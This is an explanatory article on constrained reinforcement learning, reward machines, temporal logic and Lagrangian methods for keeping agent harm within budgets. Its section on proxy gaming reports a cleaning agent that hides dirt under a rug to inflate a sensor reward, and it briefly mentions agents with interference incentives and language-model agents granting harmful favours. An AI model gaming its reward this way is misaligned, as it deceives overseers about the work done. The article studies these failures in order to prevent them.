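# Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Reward Machines for Safe Agents in Open-World Environments

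## Agents, rewards and environments too large to list

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It can do this without a model of its environment, which makes the method attractive in robotics, games and industrial control. However, the agent learns only from the reward. If the designer omits a penalty for a harmful act and the act saves time, the agent will tend to learn it. Constrained reinforcement learning addresses this by setting limits on harm separately from the reward. Reward machines are small automata that make rewards and prohibitions depend on what has already happened. Both are easiest to understand in an environment small enough to describe completely, so the discussion starts with one.

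### A grid with lava in it

In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) built a grid world modelled on Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and combine them into tools and buildings. Some cells contain lava, creepers (monsters that explode near the player), wood or a workbench. The agent can move north, west, south or east, or stay where it is. It goes the way it chose with 95% probability and in a random direction with 5% probability. If a move would take it off the map, it stays in place.

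Omi and colleagues wrote several rules for this grid, the simplest being "never touch lava". The relevant rule here is that **the agent must not touch lava until it has collected wood and taken it to the workbench.** The idea is that it can then make a bridge.

The standard mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set $S$ of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment, and a set $A$ of actions. For the grid, the simplest choice of state is the cell the agent stands on. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. The process is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which training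 changes, gives the probability of each action in each state.

An episode is one run, from a starting state to an end state or a limit on the number of steps. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected discounted return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ usually lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 that arrives after 50 steps counts for about 6. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) also interprets the discounted sum of rewards as the expected total reward if the run stops after each step with probability $1 - \gamma$.

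If the grid's 5% chance of a random move is split equally among the four compass directions, an agent walking alongside lava has a 1.25% chance per step of landing in it, however good its policy. Over ten such steps, the chance is about 12%. No policy that takes that path can guarantee that the agent avoids the lava, which is one reason so much of the theory uses probabilities and averages.

Unlike in the models so far, the agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does not observe its state directly. It receives an observation $o$ from a set $\Omega$, with a probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ that depends on the last action and the state it led to. The agent can then keep a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells. The third is a goal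 that the agent recognises on sight, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. An agent that starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary cell, moves east and does not see the goal should now assign probability 0.10 to the first cell, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. After a second move east, still with no goal in sight, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.736. If the agent computes its belief correctly, it can learn nothing more about its current state from the rest of its history.

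### Why a reward on position is not enough

A reward that depends only on the agent's position cannot express the lava rule. In one episode, the agent walks from its starting cell straight into the lava, which breaks the rule. In another, it picks up wood, takes it to the workbench, and then steps from the same shore cell onto the same lava cell, which the rule permits. The agent receives the same reward $x$ for that step in both episodes. If $x = -100$, the bridge is useless because the agent loses 100 for crossing even when crossing is allowed. If $x = 0$, nothing deters the agent from taking the shortcut. Values in between don't help, because both crossings still receive the same reward.

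The obvious patch is to pay the agent for visiting the wood as well. Say there is a prize of 10 across the lava, which ends the episode, and a reward of 1 for being on the wood cell. Standing on the wood cell for a second step is the same position as standing there for the first, so the agent gets paid again. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it can collect close to 100 by never leaving. To make loitering worse than the prize, the designer has to cut the payment below roughly 0.1, and then it is too small to do its job: a detour of five steps already costs the agent something like 0.5 in delayed prize. (A payment at the workbench runs into the same problem.)

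The Markov assumption holds again if the state records both the agent's cell and its progress with the wood, because the lava rule then becomes an ordinary reward on states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a reward can be non-Markovian over the environment's own states but Markovian over pairs of an environment state and a memory state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of defining a task and proves that, for each, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward function captures. It also gives efficient procedures that construct a suitable reward function when one exists and detect when none does. The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not how often a designer will encounter them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers cases chosen for their practical interest: tasks with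 several objectives, tasks where risk matters as well as the average outcome, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

### Propositions, traces and automata

Adding "has wood" to the state by hand works for one rule. The general method separates the facts a rule mentions from the memory it needs.

A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about the current moment, such as "touching lava". A labelling function $L$ is a detector that returns, at each step, the set of propositions that are true. In the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, its input is the step just taken, $(s, a, s')$. (Omi and colleagues allow for a detector that is only probably right; for now, assume a perfect one.) A trace is the sequence of these sets over an episode. The trace

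$$\varnothing,\ \{\text{wood}\},\ \varnothing,\ \{\text{workbench}\},\ \{\text{lava}\}$$

obeys the lava rule, and the trace $\varnothing, \{\text{lava}\}$ breaks it.

A finite automaton is a device for sorting traces into good and bad. It has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, a set of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the propositions that are true now. These states are the automaton's own and have nothing to do with cells on the map. For the lava rule four are enough (assuming that each cell contains at most one kind of thing):

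| Automaton state | On wood | On workbench | On lava | On anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $q_0$: no wood yet | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$: has wood | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$: wood taken to workbench | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_{\text{rej}}$: rule broken | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | $q_{\text{rej}}$ |

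The first three states are accepting. The last is rejecting, and a trace that reaches it stays rejected because every arrow out of that state leads back to it. The automaton also tracks the order of events, so an agent that visits the workbench and then finds wood is only in $q_1$ and has to return to the workbench before it may cross. The size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the map, because the automaton records only how far the errand has progressed.

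Tables like this get tedious for bigger rules. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a more compact notation, and goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, who proposed reasoning about the timing of events as a unified way to verify programs. It adds a few operators to the usual "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$):

- "always", $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step.
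- "eventually", $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.
- "until", $\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi$: $\psi$ is true now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that.

"Never touch lava" is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lava}$. A first attempt at the lava rule is

$$\neg\text{lava}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \big(\text{wood} \wedge (\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{workbench})\big)$$

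that is, no lava until the agent finds wood, and from there no lava until it reaches the workbench. Nobody has to turn such formulas into automata by hand. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, note that mechanical procedures do it for any temporal formula, and that the automata they use can specify some things that most temporal logics cannot.

The formula above is slightly wrong because "until" requires the awaited event to happen. An agent that stays on dry land forever, never touching lava and never picking up wood, obeys the rule in words but violates the formula. The correct version is satisfied if either $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lava}$ or the formula above holds. The table already handles this case correctly, since $q_0$ is an accepting state.

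### Safety and liveness

The slip in the formula involves the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which recurs throughout the subject. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of both. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and", and gives "until" as an example of a mixture. The lava formula splits the same way into a safety property, that lava does not come before the completed errand, and a liveness property, that the agent completes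 the errand. The rule in words contains only the safety property.

In practice, a monitor can detect the moment a safety property is violated, which in the table is the step into $q_{\text{rej}}$. There is no such moment for a liveness property in a run that goes on forever, because the good thing might still happen. The difference is smaller when episodes end, since "eventually" then means "before the episode is over". Omi and colleagues, for example, accept or reject a finished trace by the automaton state it ends in.

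The technical sense of "safety" differs slightly from the everyday one. A fire alarm that never sounds is dangerous, but "the alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property. "The alarm sounds within ten seconds" is a safety property, because after ten silent seconds the failure is final. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A set of prohibitions is therefore never a task by itself, and the agent still needs a reward. In the grid, though, an agent that stands still next to lava will sometimes end up in it if the 5% chance of a random move also applies to the "stay" action.

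Both definitions leave open *when* the agent has to be safe. Safety can mean that the trained policy is unlikely to break the rule, or that the agent rarely broke it during training. An agent that falls into lava 500 times during training and then never again is safe only in the first sense. In a simulator those falls use some computing time, but with physical robots they would destroy 500 machines. Omi and colleagues criticise methods that constrain expected return because these methods do not minimise violations during learning. Their own tests in a first-person shooter show that the two measures can diverge: a larger penalty cut the number of violations in training but left the final reward about the same. A claim that a method is "safe" therefore means little without knowing which of the two was measured.

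### Open worlds

An open-world environment is large and only partly visible to the agent, and nobody can list all its objects, events and possible activities in advance. The real Minecraft game, unlike the grid, is a good example.

An algorithm generates new terrain for each world, so the designer has to write rules about kinds of things rather than particular coordinates. The player sees the world in first person, so a creeper approaching from behind is out of view, as is lava on the other side of a wall. The game also has no single goal. A player may dig, farm, build or fight within the same hour, and a prohibition has to make sense alongside goals its author didn't have in mind. Objects can create hazards when they interact. If the agent digs out a block that was holding back lava, the lava flows into the tunnel, and if it leaves lava next to a wooden house, the house can catch fire. Omi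 and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that maximises reward may find dangerous behaviours its designer did not anticipate, particularly in complex environments where it is hard to foresee every state.

Several of the definitions above rely on lists, some of which are easier to avoid than others. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the environment, and acknowledge as a weakness that their methods need its states listed individually, which would be impossible for Minecraft. But a neural network that takes screen images as input can at least learn a policy without such a list.

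The automaton for the lava rule responds only to the propositions wood, workbench and lava. Every other event falls in its last column, "anything else", where the state stays the same. That column includes the burning house. It also includes creepers, unless the designer adds a proposition for them, as Omi and colleagues do. If an agent sets fire to a village without touching the lava itself, the automaton accepts the trace.

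## The kinds of harmful behaviour that constraints address

A designer who foresees the burning village can add a proposition for fire, but other harms require a different form of rule. A monitor can detect from a single moment that the agent is touching lava, but it needs a running total to detect that a robot has worn out its motor. To determine that the agent *caused* an accident, it needs an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

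The most common form of constraint limits a policy's expected total cost to a budget $d$. The cost $c$ is a number, separate from the reward, that measures harm at each step.

### Forbidden states and accumulated harm

Collisions and contact with lava are the simplest case, since certain states are bad and the agent should stay out of them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe set. Without their discount factor, the constraint is

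$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{1}(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\Big] \le d$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This limits the expected *number* of unsafe steps, although a designer usually cares more about the probability of there being any. The two are related: the probability that something happens at least once is never larger than the expected number of times it happens. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of touching lava in an episode. The converse fails. An agent with a 1% chance of falling in, which then takes ten steps to climb out, has an expected count of 0.1 and is ten times over budget.

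*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds $\delta$, the acceptable probability of entering an unsafe state, into the cost function. In an episode with $T+1$ states, each unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe state has a cost of $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. The total cost is the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so keeping its expected value at or below zero keeps the probability of entering an unsafe state at or below $\delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, this probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$ unless the designer tightens the constraint.

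For damage and energy use, no single step is forbidden, but the expected total must stay within a budget $d$. The constraint is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)] \le d$, where $c(s,a)$ is the damage done or energy used at that step. Because this limits only the average, it can allow rare episodes with heavy damage. A policy that does no damage in nine episodes and 100 units in the tenth has the same average as one that always does 10. Wachi and colleagues also list stricter versions. In one, the total must stay within budget with probability 1. In another, the cost at every step must stay below a limit that can change over time, like the speed limit along a road.

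Subtracting a penalty from the reward, however large, generally cannot replace a budget. Suppose a designer wants to maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that no single Markov reward ranks all policies by this objective, outside a few degenerate cases (for instance, where every policy reaches the threshold). A Markov reward can always make one particular deterministic policy optimal, but training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the designer also needs the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

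### Rules about the past, and duties with a deadline

For the lava rule, the cost has to depend on the automaton state $q$ as well as on the agent's cell:

$$c = \mathbb{1}(q \ne q_{\text{rej}} \ \text{and}\ q' = q_{\text{rej}})$$

where $q'$ is the automaton state after the step. The agent pays once, when it breaks the rule. Since it can pay at most once per episode, the expected total cost (without discounting) is exactly the probability of a violation, and the gap between counts and probabilities disappears.

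Obligations to act are harder to enforce than prohibitions. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) considers a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot may collide with people and push them off, and people sometimes fall into the water by themselves and drown unless the robot rescues them soon. Dargasz treats the duty not to push people as a prohibition, which a shield (a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out) can enforce. The duty to rescue them is a task that the robot needs training for, because it has to know how to reach them and pull them out.

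The deadline does make the rescue duty a safety property in the technical sense. If a person survives for $k$ steps in the water, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{fallen} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}^{\le k}\,\text{rescued})$$

where $\mathsf{F}^{\le k}$ means "within $k$ steps". An automaton can count the steps since the fall and charge a cost of 1 when the time runs out. But the decisive mistake may have come much earlier, when the robot wandered too far away to get back in time, and the learner has to work that out from a charge that arrives after the death.

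Duties can also conflict. If someone is blocking the bridge while another person drowns, the robot may have to violate one duty to fulfil the other. If the budget for both violations is zero, no policy is acceptable. In Dargasz's approach, a "moral judge" corrects the agent case by case so that it learns which duty takes priority. Dargasz suggests that an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to rescue another is arguably justified.

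### Irreversible actions

Many learning algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails after a catastrophe. They describe an algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) that requires the agent to always be able to return to its safe starting state. Let $R$ be the set of states from which some policy returns to the start with, say, 99% probability. The cost is then $c = \mathbb{1}(s' \notin R)$.

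The formula is short because someone has already calculated $R$, the set of states that allow a return. "Always be able to return" is one of the modal tasks in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, which proves that a scalar Markov reward typically cannot express them. A cost function has the same mathematical form as a reward, so it works here only because $R$ is known, and $R$ has to be recalculated if a tunnel collapses. An agent might instead learn from experience which actions are reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) credits Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) with a method that uses the order of observations. If an agent sees broken vases after whole ones but never before them, breaking a vase is probably permanent.

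However, avoiding every irreversible change would be a mistake. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a human eating food, which is irreversible but fine.

### Side effects on others

A side effect is a change the agent makes while doing its task that its reward function doesn't account for. The 2018 work on reachability subtracts a penalty $\beta\, d(s', b)$ from the reward, where $b$ is a baseline state, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation $d$ is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. Attainable utility preservation, a related method, penalises changes in the agent's ability to earn a set of other rewards, which can be chosen at random.

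The choice of baseline matters because an agent that has to keep future options open may try to stop people from closing them. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks*, call this an interference incentive. They counter it by ignoring any future task that would have been impossible under a default policy, such as doing nothing.

All these methods measure what *the agent* can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure what others can still do. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward $\gamma\,\alpha_2 F(s')$, where the "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much others count. One version of $F$ is

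$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$$

Each value function $V$ gives someone else's expected return from a given state, $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is correct, and $s_0$ is the agent's starting state. The minimum of $V(s_0)$ and $V(s')$ equals $V(s_0) - \max(0, V(s_0) - V(s'))$. Because $V(s_0)$ is fixed, the agent is effectively penalised for any loss it causes but gets no reward for improvements. The expected loss, $\sum_V P(V)\max(0, V(s_0)-V(s'))$, could also serve as a cost with a budget.

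In a simulated shared kitchen, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a version that omits the minimum and also rewards helping. Each pair in the table gives the extra steps taken by the acting agent and then by the next agent, and ∞ means the next agent could not finish its task.

| Reward in training | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
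| Plus future tasks, as if the agent did them itself | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Plus future tasks, as the next agent would do them | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, the considerate agent spends one step closing the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In the peanut case, the next agent has an allergy, and only an agent that considers this spends two steps disinfecting the kitchen instead of one step cleaning it. In the salt case, a tall agent that imagines itself as the next user puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to get it. However, the acting agent knew the next agent's value function exactly, which is difficult to find out in practice.

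The 2021 preprint shows how the coefficient changes behaviour. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put two agents in a grid at the same time, where both needed the only key to a factory. If the first agent left with the key, it scored −24 and the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second go first, which swapped their scores to −33 and −25 and left the total the same. In another grid, an agent that gave a garden's owner a weight of 10 built a fence around the garden at a reward of −50. The fence also forced a third agent to take a longer route.

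*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed penalty weight with one adjusted during operation, and derives guarantees on how often violations occur. Even a well-chosen weight can make an agent less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the rate of harm among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

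### Breaches of law and social norms

Physical safety limits mostly concern states, such as being too close to a wall. In *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) argues that laws can be more complex because they often cover sequences of events and depend on causation or intent. Ashton distinguishes six types of law, and the table's last column shows whether a cost function can capture each one.

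| Type of law | Example | Does a cost function fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State restriction | Driving below 30 mph in town | Yes |
| Caused state restriction | A trading algorithm must not create or contribute to a disorderly market | Only with a causal model |
| Action sequence | Careless driving | Yes, with memory and a definition of "careless" |
| Actions that cause a forbidden state | Causing death by careless driving | Only with memory and a causal model |
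| Inchoate offence (a crime that need not be completed) | Attempted murder | Partly, through predictions and a test of intent |
| Offence of intent | Placing market orders with the intent to cancel them | No |

The trading example shows why causation matters. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the market becomes disorderly, the budget is 0.01, and disorder breaks out without the agent's involvement in 5% of sessions. No policy can comply unless the agent is somehow able to calm the market. A fairer cost would charge for the probability that the agent adds:

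$$c(s,a) = \max\big(0,\ P(\text{disorder} \mid s, a) - P(\text{disorder} \mid s, \text{do nothing})\big)$$

This requires a model that predicts what the market would do without the agent, and many reinforcement learning methods don't learn a model.

Ashton notes that a designer can turn a law about action sequences into a state restriction by adding a variable that records whether the sequence has occurred, but the state space grows with every such law. Ten yes-or-no variables can multiply the number of states by 1,024. In a regulated industry many rules apply at once, and some will conflict, so Ashton suggests that they may need an order of priority. Ethical rules and much of ordinary politeness pose a further problem because, unlike laws, they have no agreed source.

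### Gaming a proxy measure

So far, the reward has described the task correctly but left out some harm. Sometimes the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and the agent can raise it without doing the job. In an October preprint, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tests whether a cost can prevent this.

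The environment is a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum up dirt or cover it with a rug. It has to empty each unit of dirt into the bin before it can pick up another. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, including those under a rug. The true reward is the number of units that reach the bin, and the agent never receives it during training.

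Osei first compared the sensor reading with the true reward for two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt got the maximum sensor reading of 24 and a true reward of 0. The one that did not cover dirt averaged a reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. Osei then used the sensor reading as the reward to train a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action, for 500 episodes. Its final policy covered two cells, delivered nothing and reached a reading of 23.

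The remedy is a cost of 1 each time the agent covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Osei multiplied this cost by 2 and subtracted it from the training reward. The multiplier stayed fixed and there was no cost budget, so the method is closer to a penalty than to a constraint. After 800 episodes, the new agent's final policy covered no dirt and achieved a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4, up from 0. Its sensor reading was again 23.

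Osei also proves an identity for each episode:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

Here the proxy is the total rise in the sensor reading. Each unit of dirt that the agent delivers adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. Each unit that it covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. Untouched dirt adds nothing to any of the three. If a hard limit kept the total cost at or below $K$, the true reward would be at least the proxy minus $K$ in every episode, but Osei did not train an agent this way. This guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent delivers any dirt, since an agent that stands still satisfies it with a proxy, true reward and cost of zero.

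Osei describes the final policy as free of both concealment and abandonment, but gives its totals as proxy 3, true 2 and cost 1. With no covering, that one unit of cost must be dirt the agent was still carrying at the end. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean cells, so the reported gain of 2 would give a reading of 22, not 23.

The experiment is too small to show how well the cost works by itself. Osei trained on one fixed layout and reports a single final rollout for each agent. The second agent also trained for 300 more episodes, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei describes these demonstrations only as part of the new method. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote them during training and the true reward fell back towards the first agent's, which suggests that the demonstrations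 produced much of the second agent's improvement.

A bigger limitation is that Osei wrote the cost after identifying the exploits. The identity can be rearranged as true = proxy − cost, so anyone who can write this cost already has the true reward. With a multiplier of 1, the training reward would equal the true reward, apart from an extra term that guides the agent towards dirt and the bin. A constraint is a reasonable remedy for an exploit the designer knows about, but this experiment gives no evidence about exploits the designer has missed.

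### Harms that escape every class

A real cleaning robot could push the dirt under a sofa. The cost applies only to covering and carrying, so it would stay at zero while the sensor reading improved. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, regard such gaps as inevitable because nobody can model a complex environment completely.

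Side-effect penalties cover some of these harms because they measure losses instead of listing events. A penalty would count the burning village if any of the value functions belonged to someone who needed a house there. But the designer must supply those value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate ones may encourage harm. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

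Some harmful behaviour depends on intent, which better propositions don't capture. Two trading agents might place the same orders and cancel them a second later, one because the price moved and the other because it had planned to cancel all along to mislead the market. Their traces are identical, so any automaton or cost function that reads only the trace must treat them alike. The designer can forbid all quick cancellations, including the honest trader's, or allow them all, including the manipulator's. Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends an outcome if its action foreseeably causes the outcome and the agent desires it. The agent's value function offers some evidence of desire. Foresight is harder to establish in an agent that learned without a model, because it never explicitly predicted what its orders would do.

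## Keeping expected harm within a budget

For harms that a cost can measure, the designer still has to decide how much harm to accept. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each with its own budget $d_i$. The agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

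A policy is called feasible if it keeps to every budget. Among feasible policies only reward matters, so the agent gains nothing by causing less harm than the budget allows. If the environment is finite and the designer has a complete model of it, linear programming finds the best policy exactly, as Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The methods below are for cases where that isn't possible.

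### A short route and a safe one

Suppose an agent can take a short route, with a reward of 10 and an expected harm of 0.3, or a safe route, with a reward of 6 and no expected harm. The budget for expected harm is 0.1. If the agent takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and its expected harm is $0.3p$. The best policy within the budget therefore takes the short route with probability 1/3, for an expected reward of about 7.33.

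The best policy here is randomized, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. An agent restricted to one route would have to take the safe one and lose 1.33.

Suppose the designer replaces the budget with a fixed penalty $w$ per unit of cost. The short route is then worth $10 - 0.3w$, and the safe route is still worth 6. They are equal at $w = 4/0.3 \approx 13.33$.

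| Penalty per unit of cost | Value of the short route | What the agent does | Reward | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8.5 | Always short | 10 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 6.1 | Always short | 10 | 0.3 |
| 14 | 5.8 | Always safe | 6 | 0 |
| 50 | −5 | Always safe | 6 | 0 |
| None, budget of 0.1 | – | Short one time in three | 7.33 | 0.1 |

No penalty reliably produces the policy in the last row. At a penalty of exactly 13.33, every value of $p$ is equally good, so the agent could settle on any of them instead of 1/3.

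Achiam and colleagues found a similarly sharp change in behavior when they varied the penalty for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

The number 13.33 is how much extra reward the agent could get per unit of budget, for a small increase in the budget. If the designer raised the budget from 0.1 to 0.11, the agent could get about 0.133 more reward.

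### One training loop

A constrained learner finds this price during training. The usual method starts from the Lagrangian, which for a single cost is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The policy $\pi$ changes to make $\mathcal{L}$ larger, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes to make it smaller. One pass through the loop has four steps:

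1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs separately.
2. The learner averages them to estimate the expected reward $\hat J_R$ and the expected cost $\hat J_C$.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
4. The learner updates the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

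If the agent is over budget, harm becomes more expensive. If it is under budget, harm becomes cheaper, down to a price of zero.

In the two-route example, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta = 5$. We assume that the estimates of expected harm are exact and that the agent always takes the better route for the current $\lambda$. It begins on the short route, which is 0.2 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 1 per round. After 14 rounds $\lambda$ is 14 and the agent switches to the safe route. This route is 0.1 under budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 per round, first to 13.5, where the safe route is still better, and then to 13, where the short route is better again. From then on, the agent repeats a cycle of one round on the short route followed by two on the safe route.

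Over each cycle, the average cost is 0.1 and the average reward is 7.33, which are the best values possible. However, no single round uses the best policy. If the designer stops training and deploys the current policy, it will either be three times over budget or never take the short route. The agent was also three times over budget in each of the first 14 rounds, so the method is meant to produce a safe agent but does not keep it safe during training.

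### When the right price exists

The loop searches for one number, the multiplier, instead of searching directly among all feasible policies, and this could give the wrong answer. For any $\lambda$, the largest possible value of $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as high as the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy has $J_C - d \le 0$ and so the second term can't lower its value. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and the true optimum. In the example, the bound is the larger of $10 - 0.2\lambda$ (short route) and $6 + 0.1\lambda$ (safe route). It is lowest at $\lambda = 13.33$, where both equal 7.33. An agent that can randomise between the routes achieves this reward within the budget, so the gap is zero. For an agent that can't randomise, the bound is the same but the optimum is 6, which leaves a gap of 1.33.

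*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. For any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their frequencies, so its reward and costs are also the averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budgets, which makes the gap zero.

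If costs can't be negative, Slater's condition rules out a budget of zero, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule like "never touch lava", though the gap may still be zero, as it would be for the two routes. A zero budget also means that the multiplier can rise during training but never fall, because the estimated cost is never below the budget.

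Neural networks are another complication because they can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within an error $\epsilon$ in every state, the loss is at most

$$\big(B_0 + \lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and cost per step and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter version of the problem. They describe this as almost no price to pay. That depends on the numbers. With both bounds at 1, a multiplier of 10, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss could be as large as 11, when the highest possible return is 100. They also acknowledge that most networks in use don't qualify, since they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution over actions. A steering policy of that kind can't go left a third of the time and right the rest of the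 time without sometimes driving down the middle.

The paper's test used a small grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the learner found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single approximate policy update per round, it shrank more slowly, to near zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, left larger gaps, and with the coarsest grouping the agent didn't learn a successful policy.

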